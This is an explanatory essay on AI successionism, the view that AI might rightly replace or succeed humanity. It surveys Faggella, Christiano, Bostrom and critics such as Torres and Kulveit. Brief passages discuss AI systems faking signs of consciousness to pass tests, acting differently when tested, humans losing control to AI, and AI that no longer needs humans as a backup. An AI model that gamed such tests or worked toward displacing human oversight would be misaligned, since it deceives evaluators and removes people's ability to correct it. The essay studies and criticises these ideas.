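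Above all, Faggella requires that the successor be conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own, and that it keep expanding its *potentia*, a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza for all the powers by which a thing persists and acts. A sea snail's potentia includes a shell and a few simple senses, while a human's includes language and science. He thinks that most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered, and that minds with greater powers could discover it, much as humans discovered music and mathematics.

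Faggella's guests on The Trajectory, the podcast where he asks researchers and philosophers to define a worthy successor, have different standards. Peter Singer wants the future to contain as much joy as possible. This is a separate condition, because a being could be conscious and gain new powers every year but be miserable throughout. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said on the podcast that he hopes for AI that develops human values without replacing them. Faggella's interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

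Faggella is in no hurry for the handover. He calls the present race reckless and wants countries to govern AI development together so that people can first work out what they would be creating. On London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella*, he discussed a grid that plots the future people want against the methods they would use to get there. Someone can therefore want AI to succeed humanity and also want strict international control over how it happens. Faggella's support for such control separates him from Verdon, who treats most control as an obstacle.

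In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream* relays his claim that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at up to $5 billion and most of the important philosophers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the thinking people do). He said he organised it because the big laboratories know such AI "is likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it. Wired reported that one speaker, the writer Ginevra Davis, doubted that people could ever put human values into a machine and suggested building AI that looks for deeper values of its own. The event shows that some wealthy and influential people are interested in the question, but it doesn't show how many of them want humanity to end.

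A weakness of Faggella's definition is that capability and the ability to survive are roughly what competition rewards, so the winner of almost any contest would score well on them. If moral value followed from these traits alone, the fittest AI would be worthy by definition. The requirement of consciousness prevents this, so whether the winner would be worthy depends largely on whether competition would preserve consciousness.

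### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more cautious in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018). He asked when an AI that doesn't share our aims might still be a good successor, one we would be happy to see flourish on its own terms.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if you would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25 per cent of the value people lose by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move this figure to 0 or above 90. The average unaligned AI would then be worth about 0.25, far too little to qualify, although particular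 ones might.

Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters morally from whether the universe would be better if the AI got what it wanted. The first doesn't imply the second. A conscious AI that cared only about making paperclips would deserve decent treatment, but nobody should let it control a galaxy. Rees overlooks this distinction in the subtitle.

People who trust AI to have worthwhile aims usually compare it to children. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare it to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some strange, purposeless remnant of it. He worries that such a system could also be better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who questioned its worth would look like a moral monster. Some users were already attached enough to GPT-4o, a much less capable system, to protest when OpenAI withdrew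 it.

Still, Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and gives a deliberately far-fetched example. People simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before that civilisation reaches our stage of maturity, they show it the real world and give it control. He appeals to the golden rule, since we would want aliens who had simulated us to do the same. If every civilisation did this, each would exchange its own world for another's, and none would have to take the 10 per cent risk of extinction.

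A selfish civilisation could accept the gift and never pass anything on. Christiano would therefore test the simulated beings first, and let them out only if they would do the same for others. One reader pointed out that this isn't strict enough, because a civilisation that gave control to just anyone would pass the test, and trusting it would be no better than choosing an heir at random. The reader also thought that predicting an alien society's decisions might be about as hard as aligning an AI, and Christiano calls the procedure hideously intractable.

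The example raises the question of how much like us an heir must be. Christiano doubts that it would matter much if the simulated planets were 10 per cent smaller than real ones. But his simulated beings resemble us in the most important respect, which is that a similar process produced them. Commercial AI comes from a very different process. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, which grew out of a 2023 research camp, follows up his essay. A reader there proposes that the successor should take the interests of all sentient beings into account, which is a condition on its aims instead of its origins.

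Christiano regards a good unaligned successor as a Plan B. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably good, he would much prefer an aligned one, because it would let them keep thinking and hand over control later if they chose to.

### Bostrom's mindless and joyless futures

Christiano's example relies on evolution to produce decent minds again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) why evolution might not preserve such minds. Humans love, joke and dance because these tendencies helped our ancestors leave descendants, or came with other traits that did. If circumstances change, the same tendencies could become a handicap.

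Bostrom describes two ways this might happen. In the first, people copy their minds into computers, where they can replace parts of themselves. A mind might buy faster modules for arithmetic, then memory, then planning. Standard modules work well with everybody else's, so minds that keep their old parts fall behind. Each purchase makes sense, and nobody decides to abolish consciousness, but eventually there may be no conscious minds left, only a network of modules trading with each other. Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society", although it might contain structures more complex and intelligent than anything alive today.

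In the second scenario, the minds stay conscious but never stop working. Play, art and friendship take time and energy that a competitor could spend on making more copies of itself. The minds that succeed might do endless, repetitive work to improve some economic measure by a tiny fraction.

The difference in cost need only be small. Suppose one AI lineage starts with 990 out of 1,000 units of computing power and spends 5 per cent of its income on enjoyment, while another spends nothing on it. Each unit earns enough to pay for 1.1 units in the next generation, but after paying for enjoyment, the first lineage can afford only 1.045.

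| Generation | Lineage with enjoyment | Lineage without | Share with enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 90 | 52,000 | 53,000 | 49% |
| 180 | 2.7 million | 282 million | 1% |

By generation 180, the joyful lineage has grown by a factor of nearly 2,800, so the world contains far more enjoyment than at the start. If resources never ran out, that might be good enough. But if both lineages needed the same limited supply of energy, the joyful one would shrink towards nothing.

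This pressure makes Sutton's and Moravec's hopes look less secure. The robots that Moravec imagined competing for sunlight in space would be subject to it, and any that stopped to enjoy what they had inherited from human culture would fall behind. Verdon measures a civilisation by the energy it captures, and by that measure the joyless lineage is the greater one. Shiller's artificial beings would be designed to be happy, but even they would have to compete with later versions that were merely productive.

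So the prediction can undermine the endorsement. The stronger the competition that displaces humans, the less its winners can keep traits that don't help them compete. Someone who endorses replacement only if the successor is conscious and joyful has to hope that these traits require few resources, that they are useful, or that somebody can restrain the competition.

### Whether enjoyment can survive the competition

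A lineage can reduce the competitive disadvantage of enjoyment by postponing it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that spreading happiness through space need hardly be harder than spreading at all. In the example, the first lineage could devote no resources to enjoyment while the two are expanding, keep its 99 per cent share, and start enjoying itself once nobody can take its territory. This works if the lineage's taste for enjoyment can survive hundreds of generations of copying and redesign without ever being indulged, and if the competition actually ends.

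Bostrom also considers whether art, humour and play might survive as displays of ability. Some biologists think people evolved these partly to show off, because a dull or sickly person can't easily fake wit. But advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank already learns more about a borrower from documents than from an expensive watch.

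Consciousness might also make a mind more capable. In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that felt states are integral to the kind of autonomy general intelligence shows, because people use them to form knowledge, adopt attitudes and deal with unfamiliar problems. If so, an engineer who left them out would build a less capable machine. In the example, enjoyment would not put the first lineage at a disadvantage if it made that lineage at least 5.3 per cent more productive.

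This would be a much better reason to dismiss "zombie" intelligence than Verdon and bayeslord's unsupported claim that it is at a disadvantage. But although people use feelings to solve problems, machines may not need to, just as aircraft don't need feathers to fly. And competition would preserve only as much experience as was useful, whether or not it was pleasant, and pain is useful too. In a 2017 paper on the risks of astronomical suffering, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor suggested that a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain if that was the most efficient way to control them.

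Consciousness might instead come with intelligence automatically. Many philosophers think that experience depends on what a system computes, so any machine that does enough of what a human brain does will have it. If they are right, Bostrom's uninhabited society would be impossible as long as its modules together still carried out the right computations. But the modules might not do so, because one that plans differently from a human brain might leave out the computations that produce experience. His other scenario wouldn't be affected, since its workers are already conscious.

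*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and questions whether human control is any better. It adopts a total utilitarian standard, which counts only the sum of well-being, and argues that many people dismiss unaligned AI because they picture a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. Suppose AIs are 70 per cent likely to be conscious and, if conscious, would produce one and a half times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. The expected total would then be 5 per cent higher than with humans in charge. The essay also notes that most humans aren't trying to maximise everyone's well-being either.

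That is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that human values would fill the universe with happiness. But the 70 per cent is a guess about AI that people might build, and the figure could be much lower after long competition. The conclusion also depends on the total utilitarian standard. The essay accepts that alignment is much more clearly beneficial for people alive now.

### Bostrom's remedy

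If competition selects against enjoyment, people could change which traits it favors. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only global coordination to control evolution could prevent these outcomes. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a democratic world government, a dominant AI, or a set of self-enforcing rules, and it needn't interfere with much beyond evolution.

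In the example, a 6 per cent tax on the joyless lineage would be enough for enjoyment to spread, because each joyless unit could then produce only 1.034 successors, fewer than the joyful lineage's 1.045. But the tax has to reach every joyless unit. If one in a million escaped it, its descendants would catch up with the joyful lineage in about 270 generations. Coordination therefore has to begin before the tax evaders are too strong to control, and last for as long as anyone could gain by leaving it.

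Verdon's objection to central control applies fully to a singleton, because no outside competitor would be left to replace it if it became a tyranny. Milder measures, such as licences for copying and treaties between the main powers, would be less dangerous, but more actors would evade them.

The remedy also creates a difficulty for anyone who accepts the prediction and endorses replacement only on certain conditions. Nobody can make sure that humanity's successor is conscious or happy without restraining competition. But if people can restrain it that well, they don't have to be replaced, and inevitability is no longer a reason to hand over control. Faggella can answer that people might keep control long enough to choose a good successor, though not forever. That is possible, but the successor would then have to prevent its own descendants from dropping consciousness whenever that made them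 faster.

### Telling whether an AI is conscious

People would have to know which AIs are unconscious before they could tax them or refuse to let them replace humans. The leading theories of consciousness differ on whether a computer could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its parts at once, which a program could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of both theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of each.

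Researchers can still weigh the evidence under many theories together. In 2026 Shiller, who had argued that humans should step aside, and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published early results from a model that does this. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in simpler programs was much stronger.

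Asking an AI whether it has experiences doesn't settle the question, since language models learn from people's descriptions of experience and developers can train them to claim or deny having it. In a 2025 experiment that didn't rely on a model's word alone, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is evidence that models have limited access to their own internal states, but a system could have that access without feeling anything.

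Competition would make such tests less reliable. Once passing them brought legal protection or control of resources, selection would favour systems that passed, just as Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently during his test. An unconscious AI that gave every sign of joy would have an advantage over a conscious one that spent resources on feeling it.

The same chance that an AI is conscious can justify one decision but not another. A one-in-five chance that an AI can suffer is a good reason not to torment it, because avoiding cruelty usually requires little sacrifice. But letting humanity die out on the same odds would be reckless, since there would be a four-in-five chance that nobody was there to enjoy what we left behind.

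## Critics of successionism as a movement

Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system. Several readers concluded that Musk now agreed with Page, and the post intensified a public dispute over successionism that had been growing since 2025.

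### What Musk's post meant

In 2026 Musk described the boot loader role as a possible success, but twelve years earlier he had used the same image as a warning. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, opens with a tweet of his from August 2014 that began "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader".

Torres (2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off a mask and that his endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious,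 and reported that Musk had recast his old warning but still talked about AI's dangers.

The post doesn't mention what happens to humans afterwards. The bootloader metaphor doesn't settle it either, since a computer normally keeps its bootloader and runs it each time it starts.

Most of what Musk said elsewhere in 2026 was prediction. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that he told The Economist in July that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could hardly expect to keep final control over something vastly more intelligent. He likened humanity's likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He added that nobody could stop the race alone, so he would rather take part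 and try to steer it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That would be an endorsement of replacement, but it is a critic's inference from a long conversation.

On 1 December an interviewer asked Musk whether the bootloader role was a tragedy or a law of nature. According to a second Huxiu translation (2026), he answered that he doesn't think humans should give way to AI. He argued that nobody knows how robust digital minds are, so people should remain as a last safeguard. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish.

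So Musk appears to accept replacement in the sense of humans losing control, but not extinction, which makes Marcus's reading too strong. Still, Musk's argument that humanity is a useful backup should worry anyone who relies on it, because the protection would end once AI could restore itself, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Torres and the TESCREAL charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks that critics of successionism focus on too narrow a group. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the spread of the term through articles such as Sigal Samuel's in Vox and an essay by the statistician Olle Häggström. Successionists want independent AI systems to take over from humanity. Many other people in the AI industry dislike that idea but want humans to become posthumans, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and then inherit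 the world. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is better.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the wider outlook TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements:

- **transhumanism**;
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic branch of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s;
- **singularitarianism**, the expectation that superintelligence will suddenly transform the world, and the wish to help that happen safely;
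- **cosmism**, which in its modern form is a programme for spreading intelligence through space;
- **Rationalism**, the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings;
- **effective altruism**;
- **longtermism**, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

People inside these movements have objected to the TESCREAL label. In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two left-wing futurists, argued that the acronym makes a loose collection of groups with conflicting politics look like a conspiracy. The writer Ozy Brennan complained in Asterisk magazine that it lumps together people who disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon wants to speed it up. Torres answers that TESCREAL is just a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview, chosen to show where that worldview came from.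 The history may well be right, but a shared origin for two people's ideas is weak evidence about whether either of them wants humanity to end.

The evidence about individuals is mixed. Torres points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain for uploading. Dario Amodei has written that uploads might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". But Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out, and Amodei has rejected the idea of surrendering human free will to AI.

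The investor Peter Thiel is harder to classify. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. It is hard to say whether humanity would endure in the future Thiel wants, just as it is hard to say whether it would endure if people merged with machines.

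Torres's main argument is also aimed at people who say they want humans and posthumans to live side by side. Torres argues that once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would serve no economic, scientific or political purpose, and would keep using land and energy that posthumans could put toward their own projects. Torres therefore considers coexistence totally implausible, and thinks that anyone who helps create posthumans is in practice helping to end humanity.

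This argument treats a prediction as an endorsement. Someone who wants coexistence and wrongly expects it to last has made a bad, perhaps catastrophic, forecast, but hasn't endorsed extinction. They can still be to blame, just as an engineer who ignores warnings that a dam will burst is responsible for the flood without having wanted it. But critics would change that engineer's mind by showing that the dam is weak, not by accusing the engineer of wanting a flood.

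As a forecast, Torres's argument resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* and has some of the same gaps. People spend money on protecting pandas, which are of no economic use to most of them, and posthumans might protect humans in the same way. The first posthumans might also have human parents and friends. These ties would probably weaken over many generations, especially if posthumans competed with one another for energy. The danger is therefore real, but it is less obvious than Torres suggests.

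Torres also argues that you can't upload your self. A program can run twice, so if an upload of you were you, there could be two of you. If one then died, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If that is right, a society could upload everyone and go extinct while believing it had survived. The philosopher Derek Parfit would have accepted the point about identity but denied that it matters much. He thought what matters is whether someone will continue our memories, intentions and character, and two people could do that. But his answer helps only if the uploads have experiences, which nobody yet knows how to check.

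### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, examines why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. Memetics applies evolutionary thinking to ideas, or memes, which vary as people repeat them and differ in how well they catch on.

Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who build advanced AI know the argument that it could escape human control, but they want to think of themselves as good. They feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread catastrophe and don't want to end up on the losing side of history. Most have also learned from the past few centuries that technology makes life better. Successionism removes this tension because it lets them believe that their work is heroic, that history is on their side and that the future will be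 good.

Kulveit argues that successionism combines ideas that were already in circulation. Contempt for human cruelty and stupidity makes the loss of humanity seem smaller. The charge of speciesism draws on campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, the image of AI as our children comes from Moravec and Sutton, and theories of cosmic progress make the outcome look like destiny. Kulveit adds that chatbots now spread ideas too. Users may protect a chatbot persona that persuades them it is conscious, while companies train their models to appear harmless and content to serve. He expects these pressures to favour softer versions of successionism that describe humans and AI as partners.

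He also expects the pull to be stronger the closer people are, in time and socially, to the building of powerful AI. Researchers could test this by asking the same engineers about humanity's future before they join a laboratory and again a few years later. A single survey that found more successionists inside laboratories than outside wouldn't be enough, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more likely to apply.

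One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. This reader added that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since the belief that AI may kill everyone also lets people see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he has partly similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom, and has notes towards an essay on it. Another reader saw nothing unfair in the original essay, and wrote that people who openly want to replace the human race are dangerous and that it helps to know how someone becomes one of them.

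Explaining why people hold a belief can weaken the evidence that their agreement provides for it. Suppose you think there is a one-in-five chance that the case for AI successors is sound, and you then learn that many talented engineers accept it. If engineers were twice as likely to accept a sound case as an unsound one, this should raise your estimate to one in three. If Kulveit is right that the tension in their lives would lead them to accept it whether or not it is sound, your estimate should stay at one in five rather than fall. Derek Shiller's argument for stepping aside has the same premises whether he found it comforting or horrifying, and a critic still has to say which of them is false.

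Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, and he lists some direct arguments against it in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might someday be desirable, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the handovers likely to happen by default would be good. This is a fair complaint about Sutton, who told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad but elsewhere called creating superintelligence an "unalloyed good". It doesn't apply to Daniel Faggella, who calls the present race reckless. Kulveit's argument from legitimacy is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a successionist who couldn't persuade them would have to use force or trickery.

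### What to defend, and on what grounds

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the problem starts with the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be more than human merely by solving problems faster. She argues that calling AI superhuman leads people to measure themselves by speed and accuracy and to overlook what they value most about being human. She directs this criticism at both those who fear AI and those who celebrate it.

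Vallor's point counts against anyone who infers a successor's worth from its abilities. It doesn't count against the prediction that AI will replace humans, because a company can replace its staff with software that feels nothing. Her essay also relies partly on how limited AI was in early 2024. Kulveit warns that a defence of humanity based on what AI can't do will fail as AI improves, and he also thinks it unsound to flatly deny that AI could ever matter morally. Vallor can drop the claims about ability, since her argument depends only on the difference between doing a task well and having a life. But if some future AI did have a life of its own, she would need another reason for putting humans first.

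Another critic argues that, whatever AI is like, you are entitled to defend your place in the world and pursue your own goals without proving that they are best for the universe. If a developer shows you plans for a plastic forest that is greener and has more birdsong than the real one near your home, you may refuse it just because you like the real one. The critic adds that people who demand an abstract definition of value, such as complexity or intelligence, and then propose to maximise it are likely to destroy things the definition left out.

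Some readers found it self-defeating to argue that everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, because this would also allow the staff of an AI laboratory to pursue their goal of building superintelligence. An AI could eventually claim the same right, and it would be better at enforcing it. One reader also pointed out that AI could gradually displace people without violating anyone's property rights.

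The first objection can be answered, because a right to hold your own ground also limits what others may do to it. A neighbour may keep bees but not store explosives against your wall, and a laboratory that puts everyone at risk has gone beyond its own ground. The point about property is harder to answer. If people sold their land and labour to AI companies through a series of fair bargains, the companies would not have violated anyone's individual rights, but the sellers could still end up with no say over the future. To prevent that, people would also need collective rights, such as a vote that still counts when they are poor.

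### Resignation in the laboratories

Some people who expect replacement don't want it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) begins with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could now stop it from arriving. He was more afraid that everyone might die.

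This man accepts the prediction but endorses the outcome only as better than extinction. Teslo found his attitude common, but she writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". She did overhear people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Davis's essay also presents humanity as an intermediary step whose purpose was to "mine the silicon".

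Teslo worries more about what she calls handoverism, in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI. She cites Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. *AI 2040*, a plan by members of the AI safety community, also ends with people willingly giving power to AIs they have come to trust. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of an AI's benevolence, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to agree.

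Torres counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. But Alexander has written that he would side with humanity against an alien fleet, however advanced, and his proposal depends on an AI that does what is good for people. Replacement here means that people choose to give up control. The question of consent is therefore more pressing than in extinction through competition, because somebody has to decide on a handover, and the people best placed to decide work for a handful of companies.

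Resignation can also help bring about what it predicts. If every engineer believes nobody can stop superintelligence, none has much reason to refuse to build it. The belief would then look well supported, because everyone would see everyone else still building it. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently thought people could still do something, so the mood Teslo describes isn't universal.

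### How common the view is

Most claims about the number of successionists come from conversations. Jaron Lanier told Vox that he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, some of whom consider it unethical to have human babies. Torres writes that the idea of replacing people with independent AI has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, while approximately all 8.3 billion people in the rest of the world don't want AI to take over. These remarks don't measure how common either view is. Someone who talked to 200 AI researchers a year would meet ten successionists on average if only 5 per cent held the view, and would probably remember them better than the other 190.

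In a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied the views of about 2,500 British and American participants on human extinction. Most thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. In one experiment, about 1,250 British people compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two judged extinction to be uniquely bad, beyond the number of deaths. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

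| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants reminded to think about the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity would otherwise go on to a utopian future | 77% |

The participants outside the 23 per cent were not necessarily indifferent to extinction, but they were thinking mainly of the people who would die. When the catastrophe killed nobody, twice as many objected especially to the end of humanity, which is relevant to Shiller's proposal that humanity die out peacefully by not having children. The last row is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include a utopia populated by AI. People may mind losing a wonderful future because humans would have enjoyed it, or because it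 would have been wonderful whoever lived in it, and a successionist could still promise a wonderful future without humans.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The answers don't show whether a researcher dreads this outcome or looks forward to it, and the question combines extinction with loss of control.

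In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. That suggests little public support for letting AI replace humans, but people can oppose a dangerous technology without having considered whether they would accept a safe one as humanity's successor.

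None of these three surveys included a question about whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity, so they don't show how many people support successionism. A useful question would have to specify whether humans die out or only lose control, whether they agreed to it, and whether the AI is conscious. The survey would also have to include employees of the leading laboratories and keep their answers anonymous, since those who welcome human extinction have good reason not to tell their employers, and those who dread their company's work may be just as reluctant to say so.
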